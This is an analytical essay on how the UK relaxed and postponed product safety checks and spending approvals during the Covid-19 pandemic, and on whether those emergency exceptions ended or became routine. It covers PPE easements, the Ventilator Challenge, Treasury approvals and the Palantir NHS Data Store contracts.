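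The shortage of people to check suppliers made this kind of shortcut attractive. In the first weeks, one or two people carried out the initial checks on British companies and could complete about 20 a day. At that rate, the 3,000 offers from the form's first week would have taken 150 days if each had needed a check. A referrer's name was available at once, so officials used it in place of evidence they had no time to collect. A rule for sorting offers thus became a large part of how the government selected its suppliers. The National Audit Office found that officials had not always recorded who referred a supplier, and that one supplier had entered the lane by mistake.

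Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such lane. Northern Ireland sorted offers the same way regardless of who sent them. Scotland was also overwhelmed at first, but from 17 April it directed suppliers to a single online portal, where they stated what they could supply, in what quantity, to which standards and at what price. This was a fairer way to sort offers and used relevant information. It is less certain that it would have met England's needs, since only one of the offers made to Scotland's national purchasing body through the portal became a contract.

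## How product safety checks were shortened or postponed

Somebody had to establish that the goods worked, however the offer reached the buyers. A nurse on a ward cannot measure how well a mask filters. European product law, which the UK still followed in 2020, normally required a check before sale, called *conformity assessment*. The manufacturer or importer has to show that a product meets the essential safety requirements for its type. For riskier products, an independent body tests the product and examines its design. The manufacturer then adds the CE mark to show buyers that the procedure is complete.

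Approving protective equipment is slow. The British Standards Institution, one of the bodies that assess products, estimated that approval normally took about 12 weeks for masks, 15 for protective clothing and two to three for face screens. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which sets policy on the safety of protective equipment, reported these estimates in its evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

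Slow approval could also keep good equipment from staff. In March 2020 a team in Southampton built a respirator hood within a week, and doctors and nurses were soon trying it out. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, full approval took months longer, partly because the testing bodies had no capacity and regulators were waiting for each other to decide.

### Easements and exceptional use authorisations

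On 24 March 2020, following a recommendation from the European Commission, the business secretary agreed to two *easements*, which temporarily relaxed conformity assessment for protective equipment. One covered the general market and the other covered equipment the government bought for frontline health workers. Officials introduced both by letter and guidance, without changing the law.

Ventilators, virus tests and some masks and gowns count as medical devices, which come under a different regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA already had the legal power to permit an unmarked device by granting an *exceptional use authorisation* if the manufacturer showed an immediate clinical need that marked devices could not meet.

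| Exception | What the supplier could skip | What remained compulsory | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-market easement | Completing the assessment before sale | Essential safety requirements, and an application that an assessment body had accepted | 31 March 2021 |
| Easement for government purchases | The usual conformity assessment and the CE mark | A recognised technical standard, approval by the Health and Safety Executive, and use by health workers only | 30 June 2021 |
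| Exceptional use authorisation | The CE mark, for one named device | MHRA review of the test evidence, monthly reports, and continued work towards a mark | Varied; the MHRA extended one device's authorisation several times |

Regulations that took effect at the end of 2020 set end dates for the easements. Until then, the guidance limited government purchases to "the duration of the current outbreak", which is much harder to enforce than a date.

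The monthly reports made the MHRA's exception easier to supervise. Manufacturers had to list any adverse incidents, how many devices they had supplied and where they had gone, so that the regulator could trace a faulty batch. The MHRA said in its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it kept its criteria unchanged and moved staff from other teams to apply them faster. From April 2020 it considered applications within a week.

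The MHRA issued 56 authorisations between March and September 2020, compared with three in the same months of 2019. Approval under the faster procedure was still not automatic. The agency received 131 applications in April and May alone, and by September it had approved at most 43% of them.

Oversight of the easements was looser. The Office for Product Safety and Standards made data collection a condition of introducing them, but the Health and Safety Executive objected that this did not reflect the complexity of its work and started its own data collection, from which the Office never received updates. In 2021, the Office concluded that it should have recommended a more tightly controlled exception, written into the regulations in advance, like the MHRA's.

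### What the easements saved

Products that used the general-market easement took about two weeks on average to gain approval at the start of the pandemic, and about five weeks by November 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry presents this as a fall from 12 weeks in the approval time for masks, but the averages cover all products under the easement, including face screens, which were quick to approve anyway. Masks made up about 60% of products under the easement between April and September. If their share was similar at the start, masks cannot have taken much more than three weeks on average to approve. That is still a large reduction, though it may have been much smaller by November.

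Among products using the general-market easement, 85% of masks, 60% of clothing and 26% of face screens failed during assessment. Among health service products, 60% of masks, 55% of clothing and 31% of face screens failed. The Office for Product Safety and Standards was not surprised, because many manufacturers were new to the work, and stated that the failed products did not reach the market. If so, the checks worked, but the failure rates show how risky it was to permit sales before an assessment had finished.

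Officials were too optimistic in expecting honest manufacturers to comply and fraudsters to ignore the scheme altogether, which would have limited the harm from the easements. Once some unmarked equipment was legal, a missing mark no longer proved that anything was wrong, and inspectors had to look into each case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that unscrupulous suppliers could easily abuse the easements and that large volumes of equipment arrived with little or no paperwork. In June 2020 the British Safety Industry Federation, a trade association, complained that the market was "awash" with non-compliant equipment. It had told its members not to sell such goods, and they were losing business to companies that did. The federation reported more than 200 suppliers.

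The effect of the easements is hard to separate from that of the shortage, because desperate buyers and high prices would have attracted bad products under any rules. The Health and Safety Executive reported that more non-compliant equipment reached the market than before, but it was comparing the pandemic with a period when it regarded protective equipment as low-risk.

### Inspection moved to the warehouse

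The government also loosened its own checks before buying. In April 2020 senior officials asked the buying team to "take slightly more risk on due diligence" by relaxing the technical check on suppliers' certificates and test reports. The officials feared losing offers while specialists read the documents. The Treasury approved the riskier spending.

Documents were a weak safeguard in any case. Fraudsters fooled buyers without specialist training by forging safety certificates and inventing testing bodies. Sometimes even an expert could judge a certificate only by comparing it with the goods, and by then the government had already bought them.

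The main check on equipment took place at a warehouse in Daventry, in the English Midlands. By 9 April about 4.5 million items were waiting there for clearance. Two days later the Health and Safety Executive agreed that staff could release anything with a genuine CE mark without consulting the Executive. This helped clear the queue but relied on staff being able to recognise a genuine mark. Six organisations logged inspection results by hand on a spreadsheet. In July the Executive was still finding that equipment had gone out uninspected or below standard. A faster, more formal process was not in place until October.

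By December 2020, 12.69 billion items had passed quality checks, about 42% of the 30 billion that the government held or had on order. The other 58% included goods not yet delivered. By April 2022, officials had assessed 96.6% of the stock and classed 7.5% as unfit to supply to health and care services.

Checking products before distribution instead of before purchase changed who bore the risk. If inspectors in Daventry rejected a gown, the taxpayer lost money but no nurse wore it, whereas releasing it without inspection put the nurse at risk as well. A late check could therefore protect staff almost as well as an early one, provided that it happened and enough usable stock remained.

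The UK had too little testing capacity to make sure that protective equipment met safety standards. It had only one accredited testing house for FFP3 masks, the type with the highest filtration. By July 2020, the wait for surgical gown tests was between three months and a year. Inspectors at ports and airports caught some bad shipments. The Office for Product Safety and Standards checked 59 consignments of masks and face shields and found 86% non-compliant, though it had chosen them because they looked suspicious.

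In Wales, the Surgical Materials Testing Laboratory still examined goods before buyers awarded a contract, and suppliers had 24 hours to answer its follow-up questions. This is evidence that buyers can have goods tested before purchase even when the need is urgent. But Wales awarded only 35 contracts for protective equipment, and even so, sorting the offers could take ten days. England would have needed far more laboratory staff to do the same.

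### Ventilators: testing during development

On 16 March 2020 the Prime Minister asked British industry to design and build ventilators, a programme that became known as the Ventilator Challenge. The government wanted machines within weeks, but the MHRA told the National Audit Office that approval could normally take 18 to 24 months (*Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators*, 2020).

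The Ventilator Challenge ran design, approval and factory preparation at the same time, whereas a company would normally do them in sequence. A panel of intensive care doctors, regulators and device-testing experts reviewed the designs as they developed, meeting 12 times between 18 March and 21 May. After some early rejections it supported 17 participants, and it dropped designs that were unlikely to pass in time or that the country no longer needed. MHRA staff commented on designs while engineers could still change them. The Cabinet Office paid companies to order parts and set up production before anyone knew which machines would pass.

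The programme's largest risk was therefore financial. According to the Cabinet Office's *Notable Disclosures Financial Statements* (2026), the department wrote off £143.1 million in 2020-21 for designs and parts that never went into production. The National Audit Office had earlier estimated that the government spent £113 million before VAT, out of a total of £277 million, on machines it did not buy. Including those failures, the programme's ventilators cost about £18,300 each on average, compared with £22,300 for those the health department bought on the market. The machines varied too much for this to prove better value, but it suggests that the write-off was a reasonable price for keeping several options open. The Public Accounts Committee's *Fifth Annual Report of the Chair of the Committee of Public Accounts* calls the programme "unorthodox (for Whitehall) but effective".

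All four designs the Cabinet Office ordered were based on existing machines. Much of the time saved therefore came from choosing products whose basic design was already proven. Entirely new designs took longer, and by early summer the government no longer needed them.

Dyson, the household appliance company, was among those that won no contract. Boris Johnson and Michael Gove encouraged officials to buy its ventilator, but the order was conditional on MHRA approval, so the regulator had the final say. The assessors judged the machine less clinically viable than its rivals. The BBC's *Michael Gove denies trying to circumvent Dyson ventilator checks* quotes an email that accused Gove of wanting to get round even the accelerated process and said the regulator "absolutely will not cut any corners" on critical patient safety. Gove denied putting any pressure on the MHRA.

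Approved machines carried labels restricting their use to the pandemic, and manufacturers had to report incidents within five days. The MHRA issued no safety alerts about any device from the programme. That record is encouraging but limited, because few of the machines were used. By mid-September 2020 the government had sent hospitals only about 2,150 of the ventilators it had built or bought, and most of the rest were in storage.

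A machine with a CE mark could also be unsuitable. The first model that the health department bought abroad, the Shangri-La 510S, appeared to comply with the rules, but it was a ventilator designed mainly for moving patients. The doctors advising on overseas purchases usually had little more than marketing material to judge from. An intensive care consultant in the West Midlands warned that using the model could cause "significant patient harm, including death". The department withdrew the machines on 19 April and lost about £1.2 million after a partial refund. Doctors had examined the British designs, which had no CE mark, more closely than this import, and for intensive care their examination was a more useful check than the mark.

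### Antibody tests in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further than the British regulators. On 16 March 2020 it announced that it would not object if companies skipped its review before selling antibody tests, which check blood for signs of a past infection. A company only had to validate its own test and notify the agency (Mezher 2020, *FDA tightens oversight of antibody tests for COVID-19*).

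At the end of March, 37 antibody tests were on sale. A month later there were about 164, according to the trade publication MD+DI. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval, and others claimed their tests could diagnose a current infection. When the US National Institutes of Health independently evaluated tests, a worrying number performed poorly. A bad antibody test can cause harm indirectly, because people who wrongly believe they have had the virus may take fewer precautions.

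On 4 May, seven weeks after opening the market, the FDA required commercial manufacturers to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their data. The legal news service JD Supra reports that companies already selling tests had ten business days to do so. The FDA later removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and issued import alerts on 88 companies, according to MedTech Dive.

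When the policy changed, Shah and Shuren defended the FDA's approach in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* as a careful balancing of risks and benefits. This defence has some merit. In March the agency had few tests to choose from and little data. By May it had authorised 12 tests and could have others evaluated at the National Cancer Institute, according to a letter from the FDA (2020).

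Jeff Shuren took a harsher view in a 2021 article with a colleague, Timothy Stenzel. They called the March policy flawed and wrote that they would not have allowed the tests to be sold without review if they had known what they had since learned. They conceded that other causes may have contributed to the flood of bad products, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". Fierce Biotech reports that they recommended building the capacity to evaluate tests before the next outbreak.

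### A later check or a lower standard

When British ministers approved the easements, they wanted the announcement to stress that the government was streamlining the process and that clinical standards would stay the same. The essential safety requirements for masks did not change in March 2020, but buyers who relaxed the technical check accepted weaker proof that a mask met them. For the wearer, that can have the same effect as a lower standard. The FDA likewise still expected antibody tests to work, but it left each company to judge whether its own test did.

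The government at first openly lowered the standard for ventilators. A senior doctor and her engineer husband wrote the first specification in a day, and it was very basic. The version the MHRA published on 18 March described "minimally acceptable" performance and allowed machines that could keep a patient stable for a few hours. Because the standard was in writing, doctors could see what it left out. By 10 April the MHRA had revised it to reflect what doctors had learned from treating Covid-19 patients, for example by giving more weight to clearing fluid from the airways. A modest standard that experts test rigorously may well be safer than a demanding one that nobody has time to enforce.

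Postponing a safety check is easiest to defend when the check still happens before the harm it is meant to prevent. A mask would need to be checked before anyone wears it, and an antibody test before anyone relies on its result. Whoever postpones the check also needs enough inspectors and laboratories to carry it out later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK had relaxed its early checks without a matching system of testing and inspection, and recommended that regulators plan in advance how to expand testing and inspection.

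## How spending approval worked under time pressure

Ministers never suspended spending approval, though they openly relaxed product checks through letters and guidance. Somebody still had to sign off each contract for protective equipment, and Treasury ministers had to agree the budgets. But the people giving approval often had too little time or information to judge a request, and no realistic way to turn it down.

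### Who had to approve the spending

Each UK government department has an *accounting officer*, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) restates the four tests the accounting officer applies. The spending must have legal, parliamentary and Treasury authority (regularity), meet the standards of public conduct (propriety), be worth the cost compared with the alternatives (value for money) and be achievable as planned (feasibility).

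The Treasury, the finance ministry, sets limits above which a department needs its consent to commit money. The department also needs consent for anything novel, contentious or likely to set a costly precedent, whatever the amount. Commercial specialists in the Cabinet Office examine large contracts and can sometimes improve the terms.

Sending every deal for protective equipment through this whole chain would have taken too long, so the Treasury gave the health department a budget and let the department's accounting officers approve individual deals. They had to scrutinise each payment and make reasonable attempts to pay no more than 25% above the average price. The department also had to send a weekly update comparing its purchases with demand, keep advance payments to a minimum and inspect goods in the UK before issuing them.

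Chris Young, a finance director at the health department and one of its accounting officers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the 25% limit was a guide, not a cap. Exceeding it did not oblige him to go back to the Treasury. Counsel showed him an offer that priced one product 900% above the benchmark and another 400% above. Young said he would have been less likely to approve such a deal, but his decision would have depended on how soon the NHS would run out of supplies.

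The average also moved with the market. Young recalled that it covered the previous seven days, while the UK Covid-19 Inquiry puts it at two weeks in its report on pandemic purchasing. With a seven-day average, a department could have paid 25% more every week and still met the condition, though after four weeks it would have been paying about 2.4 times the original price. At best, the limit could catch deals that were out of line with other recent ones, and often it could not do even that because overloaded officials did not match the price data accurately to the equipment on offer. David Williams, the most senior of the accounting officers who approved these deals, said the price that mattered in the end was "what you could actually do a deal for".

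### Three people and a checklist

Before the pandemic, the health department rarely needed a formal assessment by an accounting officer. Young could remember only one, connected with a possible hard Brexit. In the spring of 2020, three people shared the work. Williams took the offers above £100 million, about ten in all. Young and his fellow finance director Jon Fundrey took the rest, working a rota from 7 am to 10 pm, seven days a week. None of the three had specific training in emergency purchasing.

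By Young's count, the department processed 322 contracts between March and June, just under four a day. The busiest days, 18 May and 1 June, each brought 11 approvals. Over a 15-hour day, that is about 80 minutes per approval, minus time spent in meetings and on offers the accounting officers rejected. An experienced official could read a summary and ask a few questions in that time, but each offer came with up to a dozen technical, contractual and financial documents, and the accounting officers also had to consult five sets of data on the market and the buying strategy.

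Young did not read most of the documents and did not think it was his job. If the checklist at the front of each pack showed that earlier teams had completed their checks, he relied on them. He paid closer attention to the price, the share payable in advance and the number of days before the product ran out. In his view, coming last kept him independent, and his step was never a bottleneck.

This division of labour was reasonable, since a finance director cannot judge a test certificate. But his signature gave little protection against earlier mistakes, because he could not tell when a box had been ticked in error. He also accepted riskier deals because he understood that inspection on arrival would always keep unsuitable equipment out of the NHS. The Health and Safety Executive's findings that July showed that inspection did not always do so.

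To save time, the accounting officers also let the team that recommended deals approve any that clearly met the Treasury's conditions. Young had described this standard in writing as a "basic sniff test", and he conceded at the hearing that he could have used crisper language. The delegation was a sensible way to speed up simple purchases, but it meant that the same team both proposed and approved them.

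### Requests that came too late to refuse

Stephen Barclay was Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for public spending. On 22 March 2020, his officials told him that the health secretary had approved buying $20 million of protective equipment from Meheco, a Chinese supplier. They advised him to agree to this purchase, but not to a larger sum of £100 million until the department had worked through further concerns.

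The next day, Barclay's office told the department of his "deep discomfort" at the apparent lack of safety checks on the products. The department's accounting officer was confident that the purchase met the spending rules. The Treasury had also heard that only two weeks of stock remained, and Barclay wrote in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he felt he had no option but to approve the purchase.

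It is hard to see what else he could have done, since a refusal might have left nurses without protection and nobody in the Treasury could have tested the goods. His officials' advice to withhold the £100 million was more useful than his objection, because it limited the amount at risk while they asked questions.

On 24 March the department asked for £75 million to order testing kits in advance. Barclay wanted to see modelling of how many the country would need, but the department replied that there was no time. He approved the order the same day and asked for the figures afterwards.

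Barclay was also under pressure from the Prime Minister's office, which complained twice in this period that the Treasury was holding up purchases. Treasury officials found that in both cases the health department had never sent the request. Barclay wrote that the complaints still reinforced the expectation that he would decide very quickly.

In July 2020, Lord Agnew, a minister, had less than a day to approve NHS Test and Trace's request for £1.12 billion of laboratory capacity. He objected that the need was not new, and the state of the market cannot excuse such a late request. Officials had already written a business case for 500,000 tests a day, but the health department raised the target to 800,000 while the case was awaiting approval, and they had to write it again. Simon Ridley, who headed the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, said the process had "clearly not been right". Departments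 were making decisions one after another instead of in parallel, and the last people to see the request had to make up the lost time. Agnew told the Inquiry that he was "never in control" and that others had usually all but made a decision before it reached him.

Baroness Harding, who ran the testing programme, made the opposite complaint. She said that limits on what it could spend without Treasury consent caused shortages of capacity that autumn. Both complaints may well be fair. In August 2020 the programme gained authority to spend up to £25 million without asking the Treasury, which would have removed the need for some smaller requests, but spending a billion pounds still required consent.

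### Why the department resisted questions

Young thought the Treasury's ministers had undermined their own arrangement. They gave the accounting officers authority to approve deals, then asked for large volumes of data more often than the department could manage. Some of the data did not yet exist, and he said Treasury officials knew this. Collecting the data risked distracting staff from finding equipment and checking suppliers. He also said that short-notice requests for approval often followed long discussions with Treasury officials, who spoke to the department every day. Ministers may have felt rushed into decisions that their own officials had expected.

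This argument is strong for March and April, because a weekly report cannot do much to control spending if its figures are guesses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that the department was under severe pressure at first, but concludes that it should have shared more information as the market settled. In January 2021, Barclay was still complaining about late requests and poor data.

The buyers and the Treasury disagreed less than it seemed. When counsel asked Young what would most improve the process in another pandemic, he chose live data on stocks. Barclay also complained about gaps in the stock data. Better records, set up in advance, would have helped the buyers and let the Treasury get its answers without taking staff away from their work.

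### Refusing after the money had gone

Some requests reached the Treasury after the department had committed the money. Under its current guidance, the Treasury can give *retrospective approval* only if it would have agreed had the department asked at the right time. If a law specifically requires Treasury consent, spending without it is unlawful, and later approval cannot make it lawful.

In December 2020 and January 2021, the Treasury refused retrospective requests to approve spending of about £677 million on warehousing and logistics, £13 billion on protective equipment and £400 million on ventilators. Barclay refused to approve the warehousing and logistics costs because the requests were retrospective, although his officials had advised him to approve them.

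Barclay could not cancel the purchases by refusing consent. The Treasury still gave the department the budget to cover its overspending, to protect frontline services. But without consent the spending was *irregular*, meaning it lacked proper authority. Barclay insisted on this classification because he wanted the National Audit Office to notice the department's repeated late requests. This was a sensible use of the little power he had left, because a department loses nothing by failing to ask first if the Treasury approves every worthwhile purchase afterwards.

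In a report published in January 2022, the head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on the Department of Health and Social Care's 2020-21 accounts, meaning he could not fully endorse them. One reason was that £1.3 billion of Covid-19 spending had lacked Treasury approval or broken the Treasury's conditions. According to the trade publication HSJ, this included a consultancy contract that the department had extended past £150 million, the point at which it should have sought approval. Neither Barclay's statement nor the auditor's report explains why the £1.3 billion figure was so much lower than the £13 billion Barclay had refused to approve for protective equipment alone, so it would be wrong to treat the larger sum as the final total of irregular spending.

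Parliament followed up in June 2022, when the Public Accounts Committee's *Department of Health and Social Care 2020–21 Annual Report and Accounts* (2022) criticised the department for regularly failing to follow spending rules and noted an estimated £18 million of unapproved special payments in the year before. Barclay's refusal thus contributed to a public record of the problem, though more than a year later.

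There is little sign that it changed the department's habits in the meantime. At midday on a Friday in July 2021, Barclay's officials received a request for rapid tests. They didn't learn that it was urgent until Sunday evening. Barclay had agreed to it by Tuesday, after hearing that stocks would otherwise run out.

### When the minister takes responsibility

An accounting officer who concludes that spending fails one of the four tests can ask for a *ministerial direction*, a written order from the minister to go ahead. The direction makes the minister accountable for the decision, but it cannot authorise anything unlawful. The officer's objection stays on record. The department must send the letters between the officer and the minister to the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee, and should normally publish them promptly.

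In *Covid-19 Small Business Grants Fund* (2020), a direction from the business department (BEIS), the minister acknowledged the official's concerns but cited "broader issues that I am able to weigh". A minister may be right to launch a scheme before businesses collapse, even if the official applying the value-for-money test is right that it will waste money.

Ministers issued 19 directions in 2020, 14 of them about the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. In *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, Durrant (2021) considers the increase understandable but warns that each direction may receive less scrutiny when there are so many. Late publication also made scrutiny harder. Tom Scholar, then the Treasury's top official, told Parliament in a letter, *PAC hearing (15 June) on the Government's response to COVID-19* (2020),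 that the work and pensions department had published its direction of 8 April on 18 June. The transport department had still not published one from 20 March when he wrote on 29 June. Both departments had wanted to finalise their year-end figures first.

The health department published its direction within a day, but the direction covered less than its wording suggests. Sir Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, requested it on 28 March because the department might exceed its annual budget before the financial year ended three days later. Matt Hancock told him to continue "even where this means spending in excess of formal departmental expenditure limits", in a reply reproduced in *Health department perm sec gets ministerial direction to cover coronavirus spending* (Johnstone, 2020).

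Young explained that this applied only to the last few days of the financial year. In a related exchange, Williams and Hancock recorded that officials would have to take more risk over value for money and over whether goods would match their descriptions. The four tests still applied. Scholar's letter, written when the department was about to stop seeking new suppliers, mentions no other direction to the department. Ministers had therefore set the level of risk, but officials remained answerable for each deal.

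### What a real approval needs

For an approval to work as a safeguard, the approver needs time to ask a question and get an answer, information that bears on the decision, and a way to refuse without causing a disaster. These checks can be quick. In June 2021 the health department asked for £84.7 million to expand seven testing laboratories. Barclay doubted that all seven needed expanding, and on 28 June he asked for forecasts of supply and demand. They showed that demand already exceeded 70% of capacity and would probably pass 80% by mid-July, which risked delaying test results. He approved the request the next day. Asking gave him a reason for his decision that he had lacked in March 2020, although it did not change the outcome.

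Approvers can refuse a request more easily when they can agree to part of it. Also in June 2021, the department wanted to run two competitions for rapid tests, worth £1.2 billion in total. Barclay first refused, then funded one competition to avoid a delay and left the second for a separate decision. Officials can plan for this by dividing a large purchase into stages, so that the approver can fund immediate needs while still questioning the rest.

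HM Treasury now accepts that in a crisis it may be unable to scrutinise each transaction meaningfully. It can then delegate approval for a whole programme, with written conditions, a time limit and continued monitoring, some of which may happen after the money is spent. The Ventilator Challenge, which had light Treasury oversight, came close to this model. Open delegation is more honest than asking a minister to approve a billion pounds in an afternoon, because it is clear who is really deciding. But the Treasury still cannot delegate novel or contentious spending, and much of the spending at the start of an emergency is likely to be both.

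## How temporary exceptions last or become routine

The Treasury's new guidance sets a time limit on each delegated approval so that it does not outlast the emergency. Critics of emergency powers often doubt that such limits work, because they think governments seldom give up powers they gain in a crisis.

Robert Higgs, an American economist, set out the best-known version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or a depression, he wrote, the US government took on new powers and spent more. Afterwards it reversed some of these changes, but not enough to return to its earlier course. Each crisis left government larger, like a ratchet that turns only one way. Higgs cared more about the government's powers than its budgets. He thought crises also changed people's ideas, making them accept controls they would once have resisted.

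The Second World War offers evidence for and against him. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but by 1948 it had fallen below 12%. Rationing and most price controls ended too. Yet American employers still withhold income tax from wages, a system Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the war. Karen Rasler and William Thompson, in *War Making and State Making* (1985), found that world wars tended to raise the major powers' spending permanently, while smaller wars had mostly temporary effects. The thesis is also hard to test, because government was already growing before these crises and nobody can observe how far it would have grown without them.

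Pandemic exceptions were far smaller than a world war, and their fates varied.

| Exception, all dating from March 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| High Priority Lane for protective equipment offers (UK) | Ended in May 2020 |
| Easements on approval of protective equipment (UK) | Ended in March and June 2021 |
| Temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act (UK) | Mostly ended by March 2022 |
| Notices requiring health bodies to share patient data (England) | Extended four times, ended in June 2022 |
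| Contracts without a tender for the NHS Covid-19 Data Store (England) | Extended until a contract won in open competition replaced them in 2024 |
| TraceTogether contact-tracing data (Singapore) | Opened to criminal investigations, then deleted in 2023 with one exception |
| Wider use of video links in courts (England and Wales) | Became ordinary law in 2022 |

Most of the exceptions in these cases ended. The cases are not a random sample, but if anything they overrepresent exceptions that survived, because people are more likely to remember those. The exceptions that lasted did so through renewal by default, dependence on a supplier, codification (writing the exception into permanent law) or routine use.

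### Exceptions that ended

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act on 25 March 2020. Most of its temporary powers had a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. These powers were due to expire after two years, but ministers could postpone the date by up to six months at a time. The House of Commons also voted every six months on whether to keep the powers, and it kept them all three times. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the others expired in March 2022.

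The expiry date therefore ended more powers than the votes did. The votes may have encouraged ministers to give up powers they could no longer defend. But MPs had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a package, and few would vote down the whole package during an emergency.

The High Priority Lane had no sunset clause. It closed a few weeks before the health department stopped looking for new suppliers, when there was little left to prioritise.

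Direct awards are a better test of the ratchet, because buyers could have kept using them. According to the estimate given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they rose from 7% of UK public contract awards in 2019 to 13% in 2020. Spend Network's *UK Government Procurement Under Pressure*, an analysis of the first 12 months, found that direct awards fell towards the end of 2020 but less quickly than expected. Transparency International UK's *Behind the Masks* (2024) reports that a year into the pandemic the UK still awarded most contracts by value without competition, while EU countries had on average quickly abandoned the practice. The official *Boardman Review of Government COVID-19 Procurement* accepted that direct awards had made a fast response possible, but advised teams to plan for an early return to competition.

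The rate eventually fell. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023) examined central government contracts worth £10 million or more, excluding urgent pandemic purchases.

| | 2018-19 | 2019-20 | 2020-21 | 2021-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct awards, share of contracts | 6% | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| Direct awards, share of value | 2% | 7% | 8% | 2% |
| Orders through frameworks, share of contracts | 43% | 37% | 57% | 72% |
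| Orders through frameworks, share of value | 20% | 50% | 46% | 68% |

In 2020-21 direct awards became more common even for purchases that were not part of the urgent pandemic response. Officials may have been too busy to run tenders, or the habit of skipping them may have spread. A year later the share of direct awards was back within its earlier range, which counts against the idea that the increase was permanent.

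A fall in direct awards is less reassuring given the growth of framework agreements. Some frameworks let a buyer choose a supplier without further competition, and the table counts these purchases as framework orders rather than direct awards. The fall may partly reflect purchases moving to frameworks, a route the NHS Covid-19 Data Store used for years.

### Renewal by default

A short time limit does little to curb an exception if renewal is nearly automatic. Suppose an exception runs for one period at a time, and officials renew it at the end of each period with probability *r*. Let *E* be the expected number of periods it lasts. The first period is certain, and if officials then renew the exception, it is expected to last another *E* periods. So *E* = 1 + *rE*, which gives *E* = 1/(1 − *r*).

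For periods of 30 days:

| Chance of renewal each time | Expected number of periods | Expected duration | Chance of lasting more than 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 60 days | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 300 days | About 28% |

Both exceptions are officially 30-day measures, but one will last five times as long as the other on average. When *r* is high, small changes in it have a large effect. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected duration from 300 to 600 days.

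Shorter renewal periods may not make exceptions end sooner. If officials renew a 30-day exception 90% of the time because the emergency usually continues, they will probably renew a 15-day exception about 95% of the time, since less can change in two weeks. The exception would still last a little over 290 days on average, with twice as much paperwork. A shorter period is useful only if officials actually reconsider the exception at each renewal.

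In practice *r* should fall as an emergency fades, but it can rise as people come to rely on the exception. The patient-data notices show how renewals add up. In March 2020 the health secretary used existing regulations to require health bodies in England to share confidential patient information for work on Covid-19. The notices were due to expire on 30 September 2020. Ministers extended them to March 2021, September 2021, March 2022 and finally June 2022, so a measure planned for about six months lasted 27. The virus was still spreading at the early renewals, and most of the extra time may have been justified.

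Ordinary government contracts also tend to continue by default. In 2021-22, extensions made up 34% of the value of contracts that major departments awarded, compared with 5% for direct awards. The National Audit Office found that departments routinely extended contracts instead of retendering them. Emergency contracts therefore reach their end dates in departments where extensions are already routine.

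### The NHS Covid-19 Data Store

The Data Store combined information from across the health service so that planners could follow the epidemic and direct supplies. Palantir, an American data analytics company, provided the software, Foundry. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021), Palantir had already demonstrated its software to Lord Prior, then chair of NHS England, and five NHS experts in San Francisco on 14 January 2020.

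NHS England's *Data protection impact assessment NHS Covid datastore* (2022) gives the datastore's purpose as providing comprehensive datasets "related to COVID-19". The same passage describes cloud storage that would "future proof the database", so at least the infrastructure was meant to last.

| Date | Agreement with Palantir | Value | Choice of supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Help to build the store, until June | £1 | Emergency contract |
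| July 2020 | Four more months | £1 million | Direct award through a framework |
| December 2020 | Two years | £23.5 million | Framework order, with no published tender |
| December 2022 | Six months, until 11 June 2023 | £11.5 million | No other supplier considered |
| June 2023 | Transition to a new platform | About £25 million | Existing supplier kept on |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years from March 2024 | Up to £330 million | Open tender, won by a consortium that Palantir led |
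| November 2026 | Extension from March 2027 to March 2029 | Part of the seven-year deal | Option in the existing contract |

The first contract was due to expire after about three months (Digital Health, *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store*, 2020). The NHS then made a direct award through G-Cloud, a government framework for cloud services (Digital Health, *NHS signs new four-month contract with private tech firm Palantir*, 2020). Contracts Finder (2020), the official contracts database, lists the £23.5 million deal under the same framework.

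The NHS had good reason to accept a price of £1 in March 2020, but it could not tell from that price what the software would cost later. The monthly price was about £250,000 in the second contract, £980,000 in the third and £1.9 million in the fourth. The service was growing, so Palantir may not have raised its prices for the same work. Digital Health's *Palantir gets £11.5m six-month NHS contract extension* (2023) notes that the NHS redacted the breakdown of costs, so outsiders cannot check.

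Foxglove, a legal campaign group, and the news site openDemocracy went to court over the December 2020 contract, which they called a "secret" deal. According to Digital Health's *Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’* (2021), Foxglove said the government then promised not to extend the contract beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public. The store was supposed to close at the end of the pandemic, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that nobody had proposed a firm date.

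### Dependence on a supplier

NHS England tells its critics that it awarded the later contract through an open tender. Its *Contract explainer* says that any eligible supplier could bid and that several assessors scored the bids against clear criteria. This is a good answer to the charge that an emergency contract simply became permanent. The data-sharing notices had expired in 2022, and the contracts awarded without a tender ended when the new platform replaced them.

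It is a weaker answer to the charge that the emergency gave Palantir an advantage. By November 2023 the company had worked on NHS data for more than three and a half years. It knew the systems, NHS staff knew Foundry, and it could point to results. Assessors can score every bid fairly and still prefer the incumbent, because by then it is the safer choice. According to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, NHS England considered no other supplier for the 2022 extension because keeping Palantir was "a key enabler to support the open procurement". The NHS could not pause the old service while it chose a new one, so it needed another contract without competition while it prepared the open procurement.

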